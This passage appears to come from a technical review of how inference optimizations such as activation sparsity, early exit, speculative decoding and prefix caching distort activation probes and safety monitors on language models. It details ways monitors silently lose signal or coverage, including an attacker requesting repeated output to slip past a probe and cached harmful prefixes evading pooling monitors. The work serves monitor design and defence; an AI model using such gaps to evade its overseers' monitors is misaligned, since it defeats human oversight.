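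Both methods also work best with one request at a time. For batches, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest dropping the values that are small on average across all requests, which would make one user's activations depend on other users' requests. The model could also drop fewer values. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, it could drop about 60% of the inputs to W_down for a single request, but only 38% for a batch of four with the same error. Activation sparsity therefore seems more likely to be used on a laptop or a lightly loaded server than at a company with heavy traffic.

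### The error a mask adds to the residual stream

Let D be the set of neurons the server drops. The activation then changes by exactly the missing terms:

d = −Σ sᵢcᵢ over D = −W_down · s_D,

where s_D is the list of neuron values with every kept neuron set to zero. The score of a linear probe that reads right after this layer changes by

w·d = −Σ sᵢ(w·cᵢ) over D.

TEAL also alters the values of the neurons it keeps. If ŝ is the list of values the server uses, the error becomes d = W_down · (ŝ − s).

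The server chooses neurons by the size of sᵢ, but a neuron's effect on the probe is sᵢ(w·cᵢ). Here is a made-up layer with five neurons, of which the server keeps the two with the largest values:

| Neuron | Value sᵢ | w·cᵢ | Contribution to the score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | yes |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.05 | −0.10 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | no |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |
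| 5 | −0.3 | −0.40 | 0.12 | no |

The full layer adds 0.82 to the probe's score, and the masked layer adds 0.20. The dropped values account for 3.7% of the sum of squares but supply three quarters of the layer's contribution to the score. A flagged text that scored less than 0.62 above the threshold would lose its flag under masking.

This example is a deliberately bad case, because all three dropped neurons push the score in the same direction. If w·c₄ were −0.50, the score would fall by only 0.22. A real mask drops thousands of neurons, and their effects on a given probe probably mostly cancel. But the selection rule doesn't guarantee this, and a probe that depends on many weakly active neurons would lose part of its signal on every token.

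The typical size of the error is easier to estimate. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that neuron values roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The 40% of values closest to zero then account for 1.5% of the sum of squares, and the closest 70% account for 12%. If the neurons' vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, dropping the closest 40% changes the layer's output by 12% of its length, and dropping the closest 70% changes it by 35%. If the attention and feed-forward outputs of a 32-layer model are also all equally long and unrelated in direction, the errors would add up to about 9% of the final activation's length when 40% of values are dropped and 25% when 70% are dropped.

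Batching noise in bf16 was about 1%, so even mild sparsity causes much larger errors. For an activation of length 100 and a unit-length w in 4,096 dimensions, random errors of these sizes would typically move the score by 0.14 at the lower sparsity setting and 0.38 at the higher one. Duan's quantization results may be a fair guide to the lower setting, where benchmark scores barely move, but they provide little evidence about the higher one, where the model's answers get worse.

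### Probes on individual neurons

Some probes read the neuron values sᵢ instead of the residual stream, and a mask affects these probes more directly. Suppose a probe reads only neuron 4, whose value is 0.4 on harmful texts and 0.1 on harmless ones, so it separates them perfectly. With a threshold of 0.45, the server replaces both values with zero, and the probe can no longer distinguish the texts. In the example above, a residual-stream probe lost 0.20 of its score when the same neuron was masked.

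A probe on the residual stream also uses every neuron in the layer, with weights w·cᵢ. But it also reads the outputs of attention and all earlier layers, which a mask on this layer's neurons doesn't change. A neuron probe reads only values that the mask can remove. If it also rescales each input by its spread, it gives large weights to neurons that seldom move far from zero, and the mask removes those small values.

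A skipped neuron's zero also looks like a valid reading, so a monitor that reads neurons needs a record of the mask to calculate its coverage. In the layer of Qwen3-8B that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined, the neurons chosen from an approximate estimate at 70% sparsity overlapped by about 82% with those that actually had the largest values. An estimation error can therefore make a neuron near the cutoff present for one token and missing for the next.

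### The closest experiments

Pruning permanently removes weights from a model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) examines its effect on frozen sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into thousands of features. Like probes, they depend on activations similar to those they were trained on. The paper reports that removing the smallest weights did the most damage, while methods that also use activations to choose which weights to remove did much less. Middle layers were more sensitive than early or late ones under every method and at every level of pruning.

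That complicates monitoring, because probes are often placed in the middle of the network. The evidence is indirect, though, because pruning removes the same weights for every token, whereas an activation mask changes from token to token.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the amount of sparsity a model tolerates varies with its size and type, and that thresholds designed around unusually large activations may be unstable on unfamiliar data. This matters for monitors because they are partly meant to catch unfamiliar text, such as a new jailbreak, and a threshold set on generic text may drop a different share of the neurons there. The model's behaviour could change as well. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) warns that approximating activations can make even aligned models less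 safe.

An engineer could easily test this directly by running a frozen probe on the same tokens, at the same read point, with the mask on and off. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses a similar design, which keeps the autoencoder, tokens and read point fixed and changes only the model's weights.

### Sparse attention

On long inputs, the server also spends a lot of time reading the key-value cache. Sparse attention reduces this by letting each new token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Suppose the skipped tokens would have received a share ε of one attention head's weight, and the server rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. The head's output then changes by

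ε · (average value of the kept tokens − average value of the skipped tokens),

with both averages weighted by attention. A further matrix maps this change into the residual stream, where its component along w moves the probe's score.

If ε is 0.02, the change is only 2% of the difference between the two averages, but it may still affect a monitor. The server keeps the tokens that matter most to the model's attention, and a monitor may need others. For example, a model writing an ordinary-looking function may pay little attention to one malicious sentence in a long prompt. Information about that sentence can reach a probe on the reply only through attention, so skipping the sentence would remove a weak signal that the probe might have relied on.

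Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two sparse-attention methods on Qwen3-8B with two long-context benchmarks. RocketKV kept 100% of the full model's score on both, and HShare kept 93.5% and 99.0%. With Prox also skipping 60% of the feed-forward work, RocketKV kept 96.6% and 98.0%. Errors from sparse attention and feed-forward skipping would add up in a probe's input too, but the available measurements cover only answer quality.

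### When a token exits before the read point

CALM, an early-exit method from 2022, stops the computation for a token once an intermediate layer confidently predicts the next token. Layer skipping lets a token skip some layers and rejoin the network later. In a mixture-of-depths model, trained routers select which tokens go through a layer.

If a probe reads layer 24 but a token exits after layer 16, the token has no activation at layer 24, and the monitor should report that it is missing. Khatri made this a design goal of *Undercurrent*, in which an incompatible engine should cause an error rather than a silently wrong activation.

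Some software may instead copy the layer-16 activation to later layers. At layer 24, the error is then the negative of the sum of the missing updates from layers 17 to 24. If all layers add updates of equal length in unrelated directions, this error is about 58% as long as the true activation. A probe trained at layer 24 would miss whatever those eight layers add along w.

Layer-skipping methods often correct the copy, but for the benefit of the next layer, not of a probe:

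- He, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSkip*, multiply the activation by the factor by which the skipped part normally changes its length. The length comes out about right, but the direction stays the same.
- Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, use an adapter, a small network that they train to imitate the skipped layer's output. The training penalizes errors in distance and angle over the whole vector, so it gives a probe's direction no special protection.

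The server can also compute the missing layers afterwards by running the finished text through the full model. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), monitors trained on a cache rebuilt from the recorded tokens performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live cache. This gives the approach some support, but both passes used the same software versions, number format and batch size, and the test didn't involve early exit. With early exit, the second pass would show how the full model processes the text, rather than the shallower computation that produced it. That suits a monitor that judges the text, but is less suitable for a probe meant to detect deception in the model's own processing.

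A mismatch arises only if the probe's training data came from a different setup than the one the probe runs on. A probe trained on a mixture-of-depths model with its routers on learns from activations that already lack the skipped layers' outputs.

### Filling in the missing keys and values

A token that exits after layer 16 leaves no keys or values in the cache for the layers above. Later tokens that run through those layers need keys and values there to attend to the earlier token.

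One option is to leave the position empty, so that later tokens can't attend to the exited one at those layers. Another is to compute the keys and values from whatever activation the token has, as Li and Harris do in every skipped layer. They keep the two matrices that produce keys and values and skip the rest of the layer, where most of the computation happens. FREE, a method from 2023, instead coordinates shallow and deep tokens so that the deeper layers can process the waiting tokens together.

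An approximate entry affects every later token that attends to it. If a later token gives an exited token an attention weight of 0.1, a tenth of the error in the exited token's value enters the later token's attention output. A monitor's score on a token that went through every layer can therefore differ somewhat from what it would have been in training, even though the activation looks valid. Detecting this difference requires a comparison with a full-depth run on the same tokens.

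### Confident exits leave a biased sample

If tokens exit when the model is confident, a probe at a late layer receives activations mostly for the tokens that were hard to predict. Let c be the probe's coverage. A monitor that averages over the available tokens then has an error of

(1 − c) · (mean score of the tokens read − mean score of the tokens missed).

Suppose a monitor flags replies whose mean token score exceeds 0.5, and 60 of a reply's 100 tokens exit early, so the monitor doesn't score them. If those 60 would have averaged 1.0 and the other 40 average 0.2, the full mean is 0.68, but the monitor computes 0.2 and doesn't flag the reply. With max pooling, missing tokens can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

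The direction of the bias depends on which tokens are easy. A model is often confident when it reproduces memorized text or copies from the prompt, so a monitor could miss much of a dangerous recipe that the model has memorized. An attacker might exploit this by asking for output that repeats the input. Nobody has measured either effect.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied models that apply the same block of layers several times in a loop. They found that the models' exit rules stopped after almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless prompts. This is evidence against a large bias between prompts, but not against a bias between the tokens of one reply.

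Skipping layers also changes the reply itself. Kang, Song and Kim (2025) found in *LiteStage* that small models became less confident and wrote longer answers when they skipped more layers, sometimes so much longer that the reply took more time than at full depth. The extra tokens would dilute the score of a monitor that averages over the reply.

### How often newer models can exit early

Early exit may be becoming less of a problem for standard models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the most a model could gain from early exit without retraining. For each token, they ran all the layers, compared each layer's logits with the final ones, and counted the token as exiting at the first layer whose logits were similar enough. A real server can't do this, because it would have to compute the final layer to decide whether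 to skip it. They then chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about five points.

| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU (general knowledge) | Layers skipped, GSM8K (maths) | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
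| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

The suitability score combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity to the final logits, averaged over all possible exit layers. In most of the newer models, activations resembled the final activation only near the end of the network, which is also a reason not to copy early activations to later layers.

The decline is less steady than the title suggests. gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, has the highest score, even though it is a mixture-of-experts model, a type that Wei, Du and colleagues otherwise found less suitable than dense models. Each test also used only 100 prompts. But even in the best result, the model skips only about 7% of its layers, so an operator has little reason to use early exit on an unmodified model.

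Training can change this. A version of Llama3-8B trained for early exit scored 0.54, while the original scored 0.46. Methods with trained routers and adapters can skip more, so these are the ones a safety team is likely to encounter. If the training also changes the model's own weights, Duan's fine-tuning results are the better guide.

### Refusals weaken while harm stays readable

Skipping layers can make a model less safe, which increases the need for a monitor. Li and Harris tested two layer-skipping versions of Llama-3-8B on jailbreak prompts. The full model gave harmful responses to 8.33% of them, compared with 41.67% for FlexiDepth and 31.25% for DiffSkip. Restoring skipped layers while the model processed the prompt reduced harmful responses more reliably than restoring them while it generated the answer. Restoring some single layers, however, increased the rate of harmful responses.

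Azizi and colleagues found a similar split when they ran looped models with fewer loops. With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still solved 69% of maths problems, down from 78%, but it helped with 20.5% of harmful requests, up from 3.8%. A linear probe still detected harmful requests after one loop, with an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 at full depth.

They fitted a new probe after each loop, so the result shows that the information is present but not that it lies along the direction a full-depth probe uses. Steering worked to some extent at reduced depth. Adding a refusal direction after one loop raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones from −0.17 to +0.22. At full depth, this difference was above 0.8 in their main test of the same model.

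### Where to place the probe

Early exit does not change the activations a probe reads, apart from rounding, if every token reaches the probe's layer. For a probe at layer 22, this means that no token exits before layer 22. When a probe monitors the model's reply, the activations match those at full depth only as long as the generated text is the same. With layer skipping, every token must also run through every layer up to the one the probe reads.

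Which layers a probe can safely read depends on the method and the model. FlexiDepth skips only within layers 17 to 32 of Llama-3-8B, so a probe at layer 16 would be unaffected. Li and Harris allow skipping at all 32 layers, which leaves no safe layer. He, Yao and colleagues skip the parts of the model that change their input least. In Llama-3.1-8B these were layers 25 to 29, but in InternLM-7B they included layers 12 to 14. A probe at layer 20 would therefore come before the layers most likely to be skipped in Llama-3.1-8B, but after layers 12 to 14 in InternLM-7B. Anthropic's all-layer probe would lose some of its inputs under any of these methods.

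A monitor can read activations from an earlier layer with little loss of accuracy. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, built TACIT, a monitor that passes a record of an AI agent's actions through a separate, frozen language model and classifies the record from that model's activations. On Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a single-layer linear probe performed best at layer 22, with a macro-F1 of 80.9 on validation data, compared with 79.0 at the last layer. A stronger version that combines several layers scored 86.2 on test data using all 36 layers and 85.3 using only the first 22. Skipping the last 14 layers therefore kept about 99% of the score and should save about 39% of the computation.

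These readouts were again fitted for the layers they use, not carried over from another depth. The best layer could differ for other models and other kinds of harm. But the result suggests that an operator could forbid exits before a layer around 60% of the way through the model and still have a good monitor. On unmodified models, this rule would slow inference only a little, because Wei, Du and colleagues found few layers to skip.

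If tokens must be able to exit earlier, an engineer could train a separate probe for each exit layer. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small classifier to every layer to judge the sentiment of reviews, and stops once the classifiers are confident enough. It takes in whole sentences and runs each one through the same layers, which avoids gaps between tokens. Scores from different probes aren't on the same scale, so a safety monitor built this way would need a separate threshold at each layer and enough harmful examples at each exit to set it.

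## Speculative decoding

Unlike early exit, which can leave a monitor with too few activations, speculative decoding gives it too many. The large model runs every layer on every token of the reply, but also on guessed tokens that never reach the user. A monitor has to ignore the activations from those discarded tokens.

### Drafting and verification

Decoding is slow mainly because the GPU reads the model's weights from memory again for every token. On a lightly loaded server, checking several tokens in one pass takes hardly longer than producing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this spare capacity:

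1. A small, fast model, the drafter, proposes the next k tokens.
2. The large model processes all k in a single forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the server accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's distribution and q the drafter's.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and all later drafts. It draws a replacement from max(0, p − q), rescaled to add up to 1.
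5. If the server accepts all k, it draws one more token from the large model's distribution.

Each pass therefore adds between 1 and k+1 tokens to the reply. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model run two to three times as fast.

The reply has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. A token x enters the reply as an accepted draft with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)), where p is the large model's distribution and q is the drafter's. It enters as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The two add up to p(x). Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the drafter gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The server accepts two thirds of the drafted "yes" tokens, so "yes" comes out 60% of the time. It accepts every drafted "no" and replaces each rejected "yes" with "no", so "no" comes out 10% +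 30% = 40% of the time.

This guarantee holds however bad the drafter is, because a bad drafter only slows decoding. But it applies to the distribution of replies, so two runs with the same random seed can still give different text. For tokens that stay in the reply, the activations match those from ordinary decoding, apart from rounding. A frozen probe on the residual stream should therefore keep working, although nobody seems to have published a test comparing a probe's results with drafting on and off.

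### Where the drafts come from

A standalone drafter is a complete small language model that reads only the text. For example, *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.2-1B. An EAGLE-style head is much smaller and works from the large model's hidden states. The EAGLE-3 head for Llama-3.1-8B is a single transformer layer that combines hidden states from a low, a middle and a high layer. Developers train EAGLE-style heads after the large model is finished.

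A multi-token prediction (MTP) layer also reads the large model's hidden states, but developers usually train it together with the model. *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (Galgani, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version for Gemma 4, which has four layers and attends directly to the large model's key-value cache, so it needs no cache of its own. Some servers use prompt lookup, also called n-gram drafting, which copies likely continuations from earlier text instead of running a draft network.

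### How many positions a monitor must discard

Suppose the drafter proposes four tokens and the server accepts each with probability 0.8, provided it accepted the ones before. The large model computes activations at five positions: the last token already in the reply, which it hasn't processed yet, and the four drafts. The first position is always valid. The second is valid with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.8², and so on:

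1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.36

On average, 3.36 of the five positions in a pass are valid, and the other 1.64, about a third, belong to discarded draft tokens. All five are valid in 41% of passes.

Galgani and colleagues measured the average number of tokens gained per pass, which equals the number of valid positions, so the discarded share follows for real models:

| Model and drafter | Drafted tokens | Positions computed | Valid on average | Discarded |
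|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, MTP | 4 | 5 | 3.35 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B, MTP | 8 | 9 | 4.26 | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B, EAGLE-3 | 8 | 9 | 2.80 | 69% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MTP | 9 | 10 | 3.45 | 66% |

The 31B model ran fastest when the MTP drafter proposed eight tokens at a time, so a fast server may well discard more than half of the activations it computes during decoding. If the operator steers the large model but not the drafter, the two should agree less often, and the discarded share would rise.

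The share can also change with load. vLLM (2026) reports that, on a DeepSeek model, over 70% of first draft tokens pass verification, but fewer than 10% of seventh draft tokens do. Its engine can now choose how many draft tokens to check at each step, checking more when the server is quiet and fewer when it is busy, so a monitor has to handle a varying number of rows per request.

A draft token that follows a rejected one is invalid even if the same token appears in the reply, because its activation was computed by attending to the rejected token. Valid positions therefore form an unbroken run from the start of the block, unless the drafter proposes a tree. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Make Every Draft Count* that a tree holds several alternative continuations, of which at most one branch survives. Two rows can then hold different tokens for the same position in the text,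 so a monitor needs the identity of the accepted branch as well as the number of accepted tokens.

### A false alarm on text no user received

Suppose a user asks what a factory in the news produced. After "The plant made", the drafter proposes "nerve gas from household". The large model rejects "nerve", and the reply reads "The plant made fertilizer". A misuse probe might score every token of that reply below 0.3 but the discarded "gas" at 0.95. A monitor that takes the maximum over all computed positions, with a threshold of 0.9, would flag the reply, and an investigator reading the transcript would find nothing to explain the flag.

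At the rates in the worked example, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 298 passes and leaves about 487 discarded positions. Even if discarded tokens scored no higher than ordinary ones, the monitor would have 1,487 chances of a false alarm instead of 1,000. At a strict threshold, false alarms would rise by nearly half. The increase could be larger, because the large model assigned these tokens low probability and the probe's training texts may contain few like them. With mean pooling, about a third of the average would come from discarded tokens, which could hide a harmful reply or cause a harmless one to be flagged.

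The monitor should therefore wait for verification before adding any score to its running total. This is especially important for a running maximum, because later scores cannot lower it.

### Software that records rejected drafts

vLLM can return the experts that a mixture-of-experts model chose for each token. With MTP drafting, according to vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, the engine records the routing for all tokens, including drafts it later rejects. It trims the record to the length of the reply when the request finishes. The engine files each entry by token position, so a later pass presumably overwrites the entries for rejected drafts and leaves only a few at the end to cut off.

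Trimming wouldn't be enough if the monitor appended all five rows from every pass. Suppose the server rejects the first draft in one pass and accepts all four in the next. The reply has gained six tokens, but the monitor holds ten rows. Keeping the first six would retain four rejected rows and drop four valid ones, and a check that only compared the two lengths would miss the error. vLLM's approach also produces a clean record only once the reply is finished, too late to stop it halfway.

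Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, found similar mistakes in released software. They tested logits processors, which adjust token probabilities, for example to enforce a minimum length. In llama-cpp-python, a popular library, the minimum-length processor counted unverified drafts as part of the reply, so the reply could end too soon. In Hugging Face Transformers, processors with a memory of earlier tokens updated that memory with drafts and didn't undo the update after a rejection.

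When Ding and colleagues tested one prompt on a small trained model, the first token fell in a chosen set 80% of the time under ordinary decoding and 14% with prompt lookup. The rate returned to 81% when they gave the processor the correct history. They picked this prompt after a pilot and looked for faults they already suspected from the source code, so the result does not measure how common such errors are.

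A monitor that keeps a running score can make the same two mistakes. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 MTP Implementation and Optimization* describes how the engine must evict the keys and values of rejected drafts from the large model's cache so that later tokens can't attend to them. But Ding and colleagues point out that cropping the cache doesn't restore the state that other components keep.

### How quickly a monitor can intervene

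In ordinary decoding, a monitor can stop the reply after any token. Speculative decoding can add several tokens in one pass, such as five from four draft tokens or eight from seven. If the server waits for the probe before sending this block, it can still cut the reply at the first token the probe flags. If the server doesn't wait, the user may already have the whole block when the probe reports.

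A few extra words of prose seldom matter, but a short shell command could fit in eight tokens. An AI agent's server should therefore wait to run a command until the monitor has scored all of it.

The last token of each block has no activation yet, because the large model has chosen it but not processed it. Ordinary decoding has the same one-token delay. If a reply ends with such a token, the monitor needs an extra pass to score it.

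### Why exact decoding still changes the numbers

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. A pass over five tokens can use different GPU kernels from a pass over one, so the sums round differently. Changing the batch size can have the same effect. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* therefore guarantees unchanged output only up to the limits of hardware precision. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that, on one consumer setup with a quantized model, processing the final tokens five at a time shifted the logits by up to about 0.1, enough to reverse a near-tie between candidate tokens.

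In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured how often this changes the text. They ran Qwen3-0.6B in bf16 with greedy decoding, generating up to 128 tokens per reply. Checking four drafts per pass changed the reply to 90 of 150 prompts, while repeating the ordinary run changed none of 60. Each changed reply first diverged at a token where the model's top two logits were within 0.375 of each other.

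Much of the noise persists in the cache. Khan and Kumar R found that keys and values written by multi-token passes were about as noisy as the passes themselves. When they reprocessed doubtful tokens one at a time over that cache, 58 of 100 replies still differed, compared with 61 without reprocessing. Rebuilding the generated part of the cache one token at a time removed every difference but took about seven passes per token.

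The number of tokens in a pass also affects the logits. Passes over two and three tokens gave identical logits, as did passes over four, five and six, but the two groups differed. An engine that adjusts the number of draft tokens to the load may therefore switch kernels as traffic changes.

Khan and Kumar R also padded every pass to five tokens. With this padding, replies with and without drafting were identical on all 100 prompts, although 66 differed from ordinary one-token decoding. Decoding with drafting took 0.75 passes per token. This would be a good way to test a probe, since different text could no longer explain a difference between its scores with drafting on and off.

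*Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (2025) points out that the server may accept five tokens for one request in a batch and one for another, which puts their sequences out of step, and that fast implementations can produce corrupted output as a result. A monitor that maps rows to requests has to handle the same uneven lengths.

### Relaxed acceptance rules

Some methods accept drafts that the exact rule would reject. They include Medusa's typical acceptance, Judge Decoding, loosely speculative decoding, mentored decoding, CACTUS and speculative cascades. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) traces such methods to two older techniques: combining the distributions of two models and restricting the choice to a short list of likely tokens.

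*Hibana* (2026), a system for fast inference on devices with unified memory, relaxes the acceptance rule for eligible tokens. It accepts them with probability min(1, eˢ · p(x)/q(x)), where s = 0 gives the exact rule. No token can become more than eˢ times as likely as it would be under the large model. At s = 0.5, this limit is a factor of 1.65 per token, but over ten tokens the factors can multiply to about 148.

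NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding* documents an option that relaxes the rule only while a reasoning model is thinking. The server may accept a draft token if it is among the large model's top few tokens and its log-probability is close enough to the top token's. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* confirms that the strict rule still applies to the final answer.

Under a relaxed rule, the accepted positions are valid and the monitor reads the text the user receives, but the large model alone would have written something else. Wang and colleagues tested five relaxed rules on 72 combinations of model, drafter and task, for 360 cases in all. At the loosest settings, replies were 1.54 times as long on average, but the median was 1.08 because a minority of very long replies raised the average. Most of the extra text was in the reasoning, and accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300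 graded cases. Longer replies dilute a mean-pooled score and make a max-pooled score more likely to cross its threshold. A monitor on a model's reasoning is the most exposed to these effects and needs a new threshold if the operator turns on NVIDIA's option.

### Speculative Probing: using the draft head as a monitor

An EAGLE or MTP head is a small trained network that already takes the large model's activations as input, so it could also serve as part of a monitor. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) try this in *Speculative Probing*. In normal use, an MTP layer combines the large model's last hidden state with the next token's embedding (its input vector). It attends to its own cached keys and values for the whole text and predicts what follows.

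Zhang and colleagues replace that token's embedding with a learned vector, called a soft prompt. A linear probe then classifies the layer's output. They can repeat the step with two or five learned vectors, feeding each output into the next step. Training changes only these vectors and the probe's weights, while the large model and draft head stay frozen. On Qwen3.5-9B, the one-vector version trains about 8,200 parameters.

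The probe runs after verification and reads only accepted text, so discarded positions don't affect it. The probe's own cache entries go into a temporary buffer that the server then throws away, so they don't affect later drafts. Several monitors can share the draft head's cache. The claim that they add almost no overhead is based on operation counts, not on timings from a busy server.

The tests cover three sizes of Qwen3.5 with MTP layers and MiniCPM4.1-8B with an EAGLE-3 head. The four tasks are to detect:

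- user instructions that contradict the system prompt
- reasoning that goes round in circles
- reasoning that explores several approaches, not a single line of thought
- unsafe prompts in several languages

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two other probes. The MLP, a small neural network, reads the last token at the last layer. MultiMax, a design from Kramár and colleagues, reads every token at a middle layer and takes the maximum score for each of ten learned patterns. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for MLP / MultiMax / Speculative Probing with one vector:

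| Model | Contradiction | Repetition | Several approaches | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.7 / 91.3 / 87.6 | 87.5 / 87.0 / 88.0 | 73.0 / 85.5 / 83.0 | 73.3 / 80.5 / 74.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2 / 92.9 / 90.1 | 89.5 / 87.5 / 91.5 | 76.5 / 87.0 / 84.5 | 74.1 / 80.5 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.7 / 93.5 / 91.3 | 88.5 / 89.5 / 90.5 | 74.5 / 81.5 / 85.0 | 75.0 / 77.8 / 76.2 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.0 / 76.8 / 77.4 | 83.5 / 82.5 / 86.0 | 68.0 / 78.5 / 66.5 | 65.2 / 67.0 / 65.8 |

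One-vector Speculative Probing beat the MLP in 15 of 16 cases and MultiMax in six. Zhang and colleagues count eight wins over MultiMax because they use the best of the one-, two- and five-vector versions in each case. The test sets had 200 to 500 examples, so gaps of two points could easily be due to chance. The MLP is also a weak baseline because it reads only one token.

The last column matters most for safety monitoring, and MultiMax beat the one-vector version there on every model. GPT-5.4-mini, given no training examples, scored 78.1% on the same prompts, which was also above the one-vector version on every model. The best evidence for the two-vector version is that it scored 79.0% on a second set of prompts on Qwen3.5-9B without retraining, while MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%. If that result holds up elsewhere, it would matter more than small differences on familiar data. However,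 all these figures are accuracies on balanced test sets, and they don't show how the probe performs at the low false-positive rates a live monitor needs.

Results on the EAGLE-3 head were weaker, probably partly because of MiniCPM itself. MultiMax doesn't use the draft head, but on contradictory instructions it also did about 15 points worse on MiniCPM than on Qwen. The evidence against the head is better on the task of detecting several approaches, where MultiMax lost between 3 and 8.5 points compared with the Qwen models, while Speculative Probing lost at least 16.5 and fell below the MLP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the head's training matters, since MTP layers learn from the full pretraining data and EAGLE-3 heads from far less. They tested only one EAGLE-3 model, so they can't separate this from other differences.

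### Replacing the draft head

An operator may replace a draft head just to make the server faster. For example, when Galgani and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B to write database queries and left its drafter unchanged, the tokens gained per pass fell from 2.51 to 1.60. They then froze the fine-tuned model and retrained only the drafter, and the figure rose to 2.80.

Under the exact rule, such a replacement leaves the distribution of replies unchanged, and an ordinary probe on the large model receives the same kind of activations as before. A speculative probe may not work with the new head, because its learned vectors are inputs to the old head and its weights were fit to the old head's outputs. If the new head has the same shape, the probe will still return a score, so tests of speed and text quality could pass even if the monitor no longer works. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this,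 and the damage could be anything from slight to total.

Fine-tuning the large model without updating the head is also risky, because it changes the hidden states the head receives. Fine-tuning often damaged the ordinary probes in Duan's tests, but nobody has measured its effect on a speculative probe.

The operator could keep the old head just for monitoring, but this would require extra memory and filling a second cache. Retraining the probe seems more practical. Zhang and colleagues needed a few minutes to a few hours per task on two GPUs, so the operator mainly needs to keep the thousands of labelled examples. The new probe also needs a new threshold.

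Switching to n-gram drafting or a standalone drafter removes the head, and the method would need changes to work with Gemma's MTP design, which has no cache of its own. If the operator turns off speculative decoding, nothing fills the head's cache, so they must either run the head solely for the monitor or do without the monitor.

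## Prefix caching and compressed key-value caches

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, a document that several users ask about, or the earlier turns of a chat. With prefix caching, the server processes the shared text once, keeps its keys and values, and loads them for later requests that start the same way. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) found in *PrefixBench-H100* that caching an 8,192-token prefix cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 5 to 6.5 on a model with 7 billion parameters. Two serving engines, vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, turn prefix caching on by default. Because the server doesn't run the model on the shared tokens again, a monitor has no activations to read for them on those later requests.

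### How a server reuses a prefix

vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine gives every full block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it. Two blocks therefore match only if all the text up to that point is the same. The engine hashes a new prompt block by block, loads stored blocks until the first mismatch, and computes everything after that. It doesn't cache partly filled blocks, so it often recomputes a few tokens at the end of the shared text.

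Later tokens need only the keys and values of earlier ones. At each layer,

k = W_K · norm(h) and v = W_V · norm(h),

where h is the token's activation entering the layer and W_K and W_V are fixed matrices. The server uses h to compute the key, the value and the input to the next layer, then discards it. When a later request loads k and v, no layer runs on that token, and nothing recreates h. The server still has to run the last prompt token, because the model picks the first token of the reply from that token's activation.

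A monitor can't fully reconstruct h from one layer's cache entry. In Llama-3.1-8B, a key and a value have 1,024 numbers each, while an activation has 4,096, so many different activations would produce the same entry.

### What a pooling monitor misses

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the server loads 1,900 of them from the cache. A monitor meant to pool over the whole prompt gets fresh activations for only the other 100, so it covers 5% of the prompt. Suppose also that the cached part contains a harmful passage of 200 tokens that each score 0.9, while every other token in the prompt scores 0.1. The true mean is 0.18 and the true maximum is 0.9, but the monitor computes 0.1 for both.

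In the tests by Shewale and colleagues, both engines served 65% of the input from the cache when the shared prefix had 1,024 tokens, and 92% when it had 8,192. A pooling monitor would have covered only the remaining 35% and 8%.

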